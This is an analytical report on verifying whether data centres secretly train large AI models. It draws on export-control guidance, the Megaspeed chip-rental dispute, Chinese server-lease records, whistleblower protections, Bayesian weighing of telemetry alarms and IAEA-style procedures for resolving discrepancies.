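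Two of the flags together cover almost any company that has grown during the AI boom. One applies to buyers who received no advanced chips before October 2022, and the other to buyers who did but have received far more since. A more useful flag is a data centre that can't confirm it has the power, cooling and space to run the chips it has ordered. If 315 GB200 racks are going to a 5 MW building, most of them will have to run somewhere else.

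BIS recommends extra scrutiny of data centres that can run 10 MW or more of advanced chips. Ten megawatts of H100s would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 40 days, so this threshold is much better for finding training than the 50 MW that grid regulators use. The guidance also suggests that sellers visit the site or send certified auditors, and that cloud providers attest that they aren't giving companies based in China access to advanced chips for training AI models. However, a provider that rents out whole servers could attest to this in good faith and be wrong.

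Under BIS (2025), a policy statement issued the same day, a seller may need a licence if it knows that a cloud provider will train models for a company based in China and that the models will be used for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Sellers may not "self-blind", or avoid the requirement by choosing not to find out.

### Customer-identity rules

The guidance is mostly advice. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal to make cloud companies verify who trains models on their servers appears to have been abandoned, and the remote-access rule of November 2026 replaces only part of it. According to Morrison Foerster, that rule classifies customers by their ultimate parent's headquarters as well as their own, so a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Chinese. The rule would not affect an American company secretly training a model in the United States.

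### Megaspeed's contracts

The best-documented recent dispute over who used rented chips concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that American investigators visited in June 2025. Reuters reviewed 110 internal contract entries from 2024 and 2025, worth US$13.3 billion in total (AsiaOne, *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier*, 2026; the headline uses Singapore dollars). The total is a poor guide to how much hardware the company had, because it includes deposits, loans, amendments and overlapping deals. *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) cites a Bloomberg estimate that Megaspeed's affiliates had imported at least US$4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware by November 2025, about a third of the contract total.

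Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, appears repeatedly as a customer, and some of its agreements closely match Megaspeed's hardware orders. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) lists an Apex agreement for 2,248 computing modules, and an order by Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, for 2,248 servers with Nvidia's H200 chips. Another agreement, listed with Apex's, adds 44,820 petaflops of capacity (one petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations per second). At 2.5 petaflops per accelerator, 249 racks of 72 accelerators would provide exactly that capacity, and Speedmatrix ordered 249 modules of the GB300, the successor to the GB200.

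A verifier could use matches like these to connect a tenant to particular machines and then look for the hall that houses them. The 249 racks, if that is what they are, could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in under a week. But equal numbers don't prove that the machines were for Apex, and Reuters could not establish which deals went ahead or who ultimately used all the equipment. The records also don't show any hardware reaching China. Even if Apex had used every chip itself, a verifier couldn't tell from the contracts whether it was training models or serving customers.

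The records also include about $300 million in cloud-service agreements between Megaspeed's own subsidiaries in Singapore and Malaysia. These could mislead anyone checking the accounts, because at $1.6 million a day they would cover six months' rent for the 50 MW site without any outside customers. A verifier should remove such internal payments before deciding whether a service has enough revenue.

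People familiar with the business have given details that aren't in the contracts. In *Alibaba, Megaspeed's backer, co-founded a military-linked AI lab*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that five of them told the New York Times that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. Two people said that Alibaba would commit to being a customer, and that Megaspeed used the commitment to raise money and buy chips. Two also said that chips meant for such data centres were sometimes smuggled into China. None of these people are named, so outsiders can't judge how much they knew.

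Alibaba calls the reporting groundless and denies any military work. It also says Apex never diverted chips in violation of American rules. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with export controls. Nvidia told Reuters it follows the rules and is cooperating with congressional investigations.

Company registers and office visits raised further doubts. According to Liang, Megaspeed changed its name and owner in March 2023, and a newly formed company called Swiftdata took it over that November. Both companies have the same man as sole director. Reporters found an interior design firm at Swiftdata's registered address, and saw no activity at Megaspeed's office in October 2025 (Cheong and Liang, 2026, *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*). Each of these facts is weak evidence. Many holding companies register at addresses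 where nobody works, and a company with its chips in Malaysia doesn't need a busy office in Singapore.

The person who runs a company may also be missing from its list of directors. Alice Huang was a director of Megaspeed only from March to November 2023, but she was its chief executive when investigators interviewed her in June 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). The company says she left that August. Singapore's prime minister said the country investigated her and released her because it found no basis for prosecution, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026).

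The legal position is still unsettled. Senator Cotton's office (2025) called Megaspeed "yet another case of diversion" in an October letter. The Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed, Apex and five other companies on 23 November 2026, but Bot Mutiny points out that the department's rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion and does not state that any took place. The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation (Evertiq, *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed*, 2026), but Bot Mutiny found no reports of charges against Megaspeed.

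Malaysia responded by announcing that it would advise every data-centre operator in the country not to host, lease space to or serve the seven companies (Faisal, 2026, *Malaysia Tells Data Centres to Shun Seven US-Blacklisted Firms*). Operators can follow that advice only if they know who their tenants are.

### Servers in a Chinese credit registry

Lenders keep records of expensive equipment because they may need to repossess it. China Money Network's *China AI Financing Records Link $270 Million in Servers* (2026) reports that Reuters found such records in a registry run by China's central bank. Five leases from 2024 covered up to 512 servers for Century Litong, a company that rents out computing. Four of the leases listed a data centre in Shanghai as the servers' location. If every server held eight H100s, 512 of them would together draw about 5.7 MW and could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in 71 days.

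The registry doesn't show which chips the servers contained. One entry lists 128 servers with 1,024 chips and a combined speed of "989 PFLOPs", which 1,000 H100s would provide, but so would 1,000 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia could legally sell in China until late 2023. The records don't show when or how the servers entered the country.

A separate inventory lists more than 10,000 Nvidia network cards at the Shanghai site. Large AI clusters often have one such card per accelerator, so these could connect more than twice the 4,096 accelerators that 512 eight-chip servers would hold. Some cards may be spares, but a verifier would want to know whether there were other servers. An operator claiming to run a rendering farm or a cryptocurrency mine would also find it hard to explain so many fast network cards.

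None of this identifies who rented the servers. The records don't show that Tencent, the Chinese internet company, bought, rented or operated them. A verifier might assume Tencent was the user because it announced a partnership in 2020 to develop the Shanghai centre. Tencent says it never owned or operated the project, that others used its name without authorisation, and that it has never had a commercial relationship with Megaspeed.

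### Site crews and visiting engineers

The number of people at a site is unlikely to reveal much. Guards, electricians, cooling engineers and a few technicians who replace broken parts can keep a large hall running, whatever it computes, and the people who write the software may be in another country.

Baker and colleagues counted 287 listed contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. These lists probably leave out the people who build and maintain data centres, so they suggest how many people might know about a training run but not how many work on site.

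The skills and employers of visiting engineers should be more informative. A cryptocurrency mine needs people who can repair mining machines, and a rendering farm needs people who know the studios' software. The operator of either would have trouble explaining weekly visits from an AI developer's staff, or a job advert for someone experienced in training models across thousands of GPUs. The same visits would be normal at an inference site. Because a verifier doesn't know how often clues like these are wrong, they should be used only to decide what to ask next.

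### Interviews and whistleblowers

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, three of which depend on people: whistleblowing, interviews and national intelligence. Unlike whistleblowers, people in interviews may reveal a violation by accident. A technician at a real inference service should be able to describe its last outage and say who complained, and a colleague interviewed separately should give roughly the same account.

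A potential whistleblower may be under surveillance, so a secure website isn't enough. Baker and colleagues suggest that the operator regularly send relevant employees to a building that the verifier controls. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so the operator couldn't tell who had talked. During the visit, employees could read the declarations about their own work on a supervised computer whose screen neither side's representatives could see. An employee who didn't know of any hidden training might still notice that a declaration was wrong.

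The operator might send impostors or leave out the people who know most. The verifier could check the people it sends against publications and social media, and test whether they know what their jobs require. Rewards could encourage people to speak, but they also encourage false accusations, so Baker and colleagues propose rewarding only claims that the verifier can confirm independently.

The chance that someone reports a hidden training run depends heavily on how many people know about it. Suppose, for illustration, that each of them has an independent 1% chance of reporting it. The chance of at least one report is then 94% if 287 people know, 39% if 50 know and about 10% if ten know. An operator who chose ten loyal people would also lower each person's chance of reporting. Defeating sensors or altering records takes more accomplices, so technical checks make whistleblowing more likely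 to work. AI tools now do a growing share of developers' coding and research, so a hidden run may need fewer people, which would make a report less likely.

### Customer privacy and trade secrets

Operators have good reasons to object to disclosing this information. A tenant's lease can reveal its costs and plans to competitors, and a central list of who computes where would be valuable to spies. The ordinary customers of an inference service have an even stronger objection, because their names and prompts are irrelevant to whether the operator is training a model.

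The verifier doesn't need most of this information. The operator could name only the tenants with at least 3,200 H100s (4.5 MW), enough for 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, and group the rest together. For an inference service, an auditor could confirm the number of unrelated paying customers and the total they paid without naming them. The auditor would also have to check who owned the smaller tenants, in case one customer had split a large order among several of them.

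Interviews also need limits. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides agree in advance on what employees may disclose and what the verifier may ask, and that nobody hand over models, data or code outside a secure system. The operator could then learn from its staff whether an interviewer had pressed them for trade secrets.

These protections make a refusal to answer harder to interpret. BIS treats a customer's unwillingness to provide an attestation as a possible red flag, but an operator may be refusing because it promised its tenants confidentiality years earlier. New leases could avoid this problem by allowing disclosure to a verifier.

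## Weighing several kinds of evidence together

On 18 May 2021 police raided a unit on an industrial estate in Sandwell, near Birmingham in England, expecting to find a cannabis farm, but found about 100 computers mining bitcoin. The BBC's *Sandwell Bitcoin mine found stealing electricity* reports that police had been told many people visited the unit throughout the day, and that a police drone had picked up a lot of heat. *British cops thought they were busting a pot farm* (Meyer, 2021) also mentions visible wiring and ventilation ducts.

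The police observed the heat and heavy wiring accurately but drew the wrong conclusion from them. Both bitcoin mines and cannabis farms use a lot of electricity, so the police couldn't tell them apart from these signs. They had to rely on what such buildings usually contain, and cannabis was a sensible guess. According to West Midlands Police's *Bitcoin Mines (1019A/21)*, a reply to a freedom-of-information request, the force had found only two bitcoin mines since the start of 2018. Officers came across the other one while carrying out a firearms warrant.

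The police found a different offence from the one they suspected. Cryptocurrency mining is legal in Britain, but this mine was illegally connected to the grid. An investigation of a computing site could similarly find that the operator was hiding smuggled chips or stolen power and had not trained any AI models.

### Bayes' rule with odds

Bayes' rule combines how common an explanation is with how well a clue fits it. It is easiest to use with odds. If 1 site in 100 trains secretly, the odds that a given site does so are 1 to 99. Each new clue changes the odds:

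**new odds = old odds × (chance of the clue if the site trains ÷ chance of the clue if it doesn't)**

The part in brackets is called the likelihood ratio. In Sandwell, this ratio was close to 1 for heat, so the heat evidence barely changed the odds.

The telemetry classifier that Rahman and Tajdari built caught 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work. Suppose, for now, that these rates applied to whole sites. The likelihood ratio would be 0.989 ÷ 0.0306 ≈ 32, and a flagged site would have odds of

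(1 ÷ 99) × 32 ≈ 0.33, or about 1 to 3.

A flagged site has only about a 25% chance of secretly training AI, even though the test is accurate, because honest sites are far more common. In a group of 10,000 sites where 100 train secretly, the test flags 99 of those 100 and 303 of the 9,900 honest sites, so 99 of the 402 flagged sites are training.

Suppose the verifier finds a second, independent clue, such as unexplained heavy traffic between servers, that is ten times more likely at a training site. The odds rise to about 3.3 to 1, a probability of 77%.

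These answers depend heavily on the starting odds. If only 1 site in 1,000 trains secretly, the first clue raises the probability of secret training to 3% and the second raises it to 24%. If 1 in 10 does, the same clues raise it to 78% and then 97%. West Midlands Police could count their past discoveries, but nobody has a count of secret training sites. A verifier should therefore work out the result for several starting odds and see whether the decision changes. A verifier who looked at the site because of a tip-off can use it to set the starting odds or count it as a clue, but not both.

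Passing the test is strong evidence against undeclared AI training if the operator is careless, but weak evidence if the operator is skilled at hiding it. With a detection rate of 98.9%, a pass would cut the probability of such training from 1% to about 0.01%. With the 43% rate that Rahman and Tajdari measured in their hardest case, a pass would cut it only to 0.6%.

### Why laboratory rates don't apply to whole sites

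The 3.06% false alarm rate applies to 30-second recordings of single chips. If errors were random, 100 such recordings from an honest site would include at least one false alarm 96% of the time. A training site would almost always produce an alarm too, so the likelihood ratio for "at least one alarm" would be barely above 1.

Multiplying the ratio for every alarm is the opposite mistake, because one honest program can cause all three alarms. The result would be 32 × 32 × 32, or about 33,000, and the verifier would be nearly certain of training after a minute and a half.

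The rate also depends on the mix of programs in the experiment. A real site may run one program all day, and a classifier can misclassify that program every time, as one did when Kimpson tested it on declared prefill.

Measuring the false-alarm rate for sites would require testing honest sites. If a test raises no false alarms at n independent sites, the true rate is below about 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 1% would take about 300 sites, three-quarters of all American sites in the largest class. Recordings from one site in different months would help, but they wouldn't count as separate sites if the software stayed the same.

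### Clues with a common cause

Raising the probability from 25% to 77% is correct only if honest sites that fail the first test are no more likely than other honest sites to show the second clue. That is often false. A large batch of inference jobs running in step could cause a false positive in a chip classifier and also produce a training-like cycle at the site's meter. Suppose the second clue appears at half of all training sites and 5% of honest ones, which gives the ratio of ten. If it appears at 25% of the honest sites that fail the first test, the ratio for sites that fail that test is only two, and the probability rises to only 40%.

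An operator that supplies all the evidence can make it agree. Suppose a job log, telemetry readings and a set of accounts would each look normal at 90% of honest sites and 10% of dishonest ones. If the three were independent, each normal result would multiply the odds that the site is honest by 9, and all three together would multiply them by 729. If the same office can write all three, the second and third add almost nothing, so the combined factor stays near 9.

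Records from a mining pool, a utility and a satellite company could support the same false account only if each source was wrong or cooperating with the operator. The operator's own records are still useful when they count against it, since it has little reason to forge evidence that incriminates itself.

### How the evidence compares

The table shows how well each kind of evidence distinguishes a declared use from secret training of a large model at a hypothetical 50 MW site whose operator hasn't disguised the work.

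| Evidence | Cryptocurrency mine | Scientific supercomputer | Rendering farm | Rental cloud | Inference service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy total | Well: output predicts load | Weakly: energy per job varies | Well: 50 MW is too much | Weakly: tests only idle chips | Weakly: energy per token varies |
| Rhythm at site meter | Well: machines don't wait | Weakly: simulations run in step | Well: servers don't wait | Weakly: tenants may train openly | Well, unless smoothed |
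| Chip measurements | Well: few programs | Weakly: declared jobs include training | Well: different work | Well, if provider is trusted | Well, except for generated training text |
| Chip inspection | Well: ASICs can't train | Weakly: many chips do both | Well: few accelerators | Not at all: same chips | Not at all: same chips |
| Traffic between chips | Well: almost none | Weakly: simulations exchange data | Well: little between servers | Weakly: large models span servers | Well: little between groups |
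| Business records | Well: pool holds a copy | Weakly: laboratory's own share | Well: studios hold copies | Weakly: tenant known, work unknown | Weakly: customers known, chips unknown |

The ratings for the site meter are based on simulation, and the chip measurements for mines and rendering farms come from small experiments that didn't report separate error rates.

For a mine or a rendering farm, a verifier could start with the chips and might need little else. A supercomputer has no decisive test, so the verifier would have to compare the job log with several weaker clues. The evidence in the inference column is weaker than it looks, because the meter, the chip measurements and the traffic all respond to the same thing, chips updating weights together. Passing all three checks is therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to three, and a site that only generates text for training another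 model would pass them all.

### From an alarm to a finding

Nuclear inspectors have dealt with ambiguous evidence for decades. The IAEA calls a mismatch in records, or between records and what inspectors observe, a discrepancy. An anomaly is more serious. It is "an unusual observable condition which might result from diversion", or something that stops the agency from reaching a conclusion. According to *Quality assurance measures applicable to IAEA anomaly and discrepancy resolution*, a technical report prepared to assist the agency, both normally have innocent causes. Neither word means the state cheated, and Kimpson suggests treating an alarm from a chip monitor in the same way.

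UNIDIR (2020), the UN's disarmament research institute, describes a progression from asking a state for clarification to reporting concerns to the IAEA's Board of Governors, the states that oversee the agency. A similar sequence for a computing site might have five steps:

1. **Declaration.** The operator states what the site runs, on which chips and for whom. Both sides agree on the tests and their thresholds before anyone sees the results. The IAEA generally sets the false-alarm probability of its accounting tests at a small value such as 1%, to limit needless investigations.
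2. **Consistency checks.** The verifier compares the declaration with meter readings and records that others hold. Suppose a declared inference service shows a strong one-second power cycle.
3. **Request for explanation.** The verifier describes the mismatch, asks the operator to preserve the logs and sets a deadline. The operator blames a batch of test questions running on many servers, so the verifier asks for a pause in the batch.
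4. **Inspection.** If the cycle continues, inspectors visit, choose racks at random and re-run samples of the recorded work.
5. **Finding.** The verifier concludes that the operator has explained the mismatch, broken a reporting rule or trained a model secretly, or that the evidence doesn't settle the matter.

Under its standard agreements, the IAEA can seek a special inspection if it considers a state's explanations inadequate. Some states have also accepted the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit more places, usually with at least 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site. A state may ask for "managed access", which protects commercial secrets but mustn't prevent inspectors from resolving the question. Refusing access that the agency is entitled to can itself be an anomaly, so a state can't end an inquiry that way.

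The agency also has to tell the state what it found, including whether it has resolved any discrepancies, usually within 60 days of an inspection. Honest operators would want to be told too, because an alarm that nobody formally closes can damage a company for years. But 60 days would be far too slow to decide whether training was under way. A 50 MW site full of H100s can perform 10²⁵ FLOP in eight days, so the deadline for an explanation would have to be a day or two. The site would also have to keep its logs long enough for inspectors to check a run that had already finished.

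### Blaming every mismatch on a fault

Sensors fail, clocks drift and chips occasionally make arithmetic errors, so a dishonest operator can blame each mismatch on a fault, and each excuse may be believable. If the verifier always accepts such excuses, the risk of detection deters no one, but honest operators will soon abandon the agreement if every fault is treated as cheating.

Counting failures can help distinguish faults from falsification. Suppose tests before the agreement show that 1 honest record in 1,000 fails re-execution because of a fault, and the verifier checks 10,000 records a year. An honest operator would expect ten failures a year and would reach 20 in only about one year in 300. An operator who also falsified 1 record in 1,000 would expect 20 failures a year and would reach that number about half the time. The two sides could agree that 20 failures in a year trigger an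 inspection, even if the operator has a plausible explanation for each one.

This works only if faults occur independently, and a bad software update could cause hundreds in a day. So the verifier should also test the explanations given for faults. If a faulty network card caused the mismatches, they should stop when someone replaces it, and the old card should fail in a laboratory. The verifier should be less ready to excuse faults that appear only when the site is drawing unexplained power. A trial period without penalties for failures would let both sides catalogue ordinary faults.

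### What false alarms cost honest operators

If 4 of the 403 largest American sites were secretly used for AI training, a test with the laboratory false-alarm rate would also flag about 12 of the other 399. Suppose each inspection stopped a 50 MW site for one day, and the site's GB200s might rent for $1.6 million a day. One round of testing would then cost honest operators about $20 million. Monthly rounds would cost them nearly $240 million a year, not counting customers who left because of the interruption or the publicity.

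A verifier should therefore take cheap steps on weak evidence and expensive steps only on strong evidence. An inspection is worthwhile if

**odds of secret training > cost of disturbing an honest site ÷ benefit of catching a dishonest one.**

At odds of 1 to 3, the benefit of acting has to be more than three times the burden. A one-day visit to check for a large secret run seems to meet that test easily. A written question is so little trouble that odds of 1 to 30 might justify it. A large fine or a shutdown requires much better odds, because even at a 77% probability of guilt, nearly one in four of the operators punished would be innocent.

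### Who should have to prove what

There is a good case for making the verifier prove a violation. Harack and colleagues point out that showing something exists is usually much easier than showing it doesn't. An operator that has only served customers has no document proving that nobody trained a model on its chips. It may also have innocent reasons to keep inspectors out. Harack and colleagues give the example of Saddam Hussein, who obstructed UN inspectors because he feared they would expose details of his security apparatus that foreign powers could use to attack his regime. A rival state could also abuse an open-ended demand for proof.

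The operator controls the hardware and most of the records, and gains from delay. In *Defining Noncompliance*, Carlson, then head of Australia's safeguards office, argues that a state cheating on nuclear safeguards is unlikely to be caught in the act, and would more probably refuse access and dispute whether the refusal was a breach. Carlson wants judgements to rest on the balance of probabilities, because a higher standard would make timely warning impossible.

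Carlson reads the nuclear rules as dividing the burden of proof between the agency and the state. The agency has to show that a state failed to declare material or activities, or removed material from safeguards, that the failure is significant, and that the purpose isn't clearly peaceful. The state then has to show that it had no military purpose, mainly by cooperating fully. If the same approach were used for computing, the verifier would need more than a general suspicion about large loads. It would have to identify a specific mismatch large enough to matter, such as 5 MW unexplained for three months, and the operator would then have to account for it.

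The operator can meet its share of the burden because the number of chips is finite. Harack and colleagues note that the more of a known stock a state can account for, the less it could be using for something else. If the operator of the 50 MW site accounts for 99% of the work on its H100s instead of 90%, the unexplained capacity would need more than two years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, instead of 81 days. This wouldn't prove that the operator trained nothing, but the verifier would have little reason to ask for more.

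Past nuclear cases suggest that how an inspected party responds to questions should affect the finding. All seven states in Carlson's table had undeclared production of material that could be used in weapons. The IAEA's board found five in noncompliance, but not South Korea or Egypt, where the table records no weapons purpose, no plan to increase production and no obstruction. A laboratory that forgot to declare a small training job and promptly handed over its logs has a similar claim to leniency.

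The verifier also needs a way to act when it can't establish what happened. Otherwise, an operator could win any dispute by destroying enough records. The nuclear rules let the IAEA's board report that the agency is "not able to verify" that a state hasn't diverted material. The full title of the IAEA's 1993 report on North Korea, *Report By the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, includes both noncompliance and the agency's inability to verify.

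Reaching a finding can take years, even in a clear case. Carlson thinks Iran's noncompliance was clear in 2003, but the board waited until 2006 because members feared the consequences and wanted to negotiate. The nuclear rules allow the board to demand urgent action. An agreement on AI training would need an equivalent, such as switching off the 3,600 disputed chips until the operator accounts for them.
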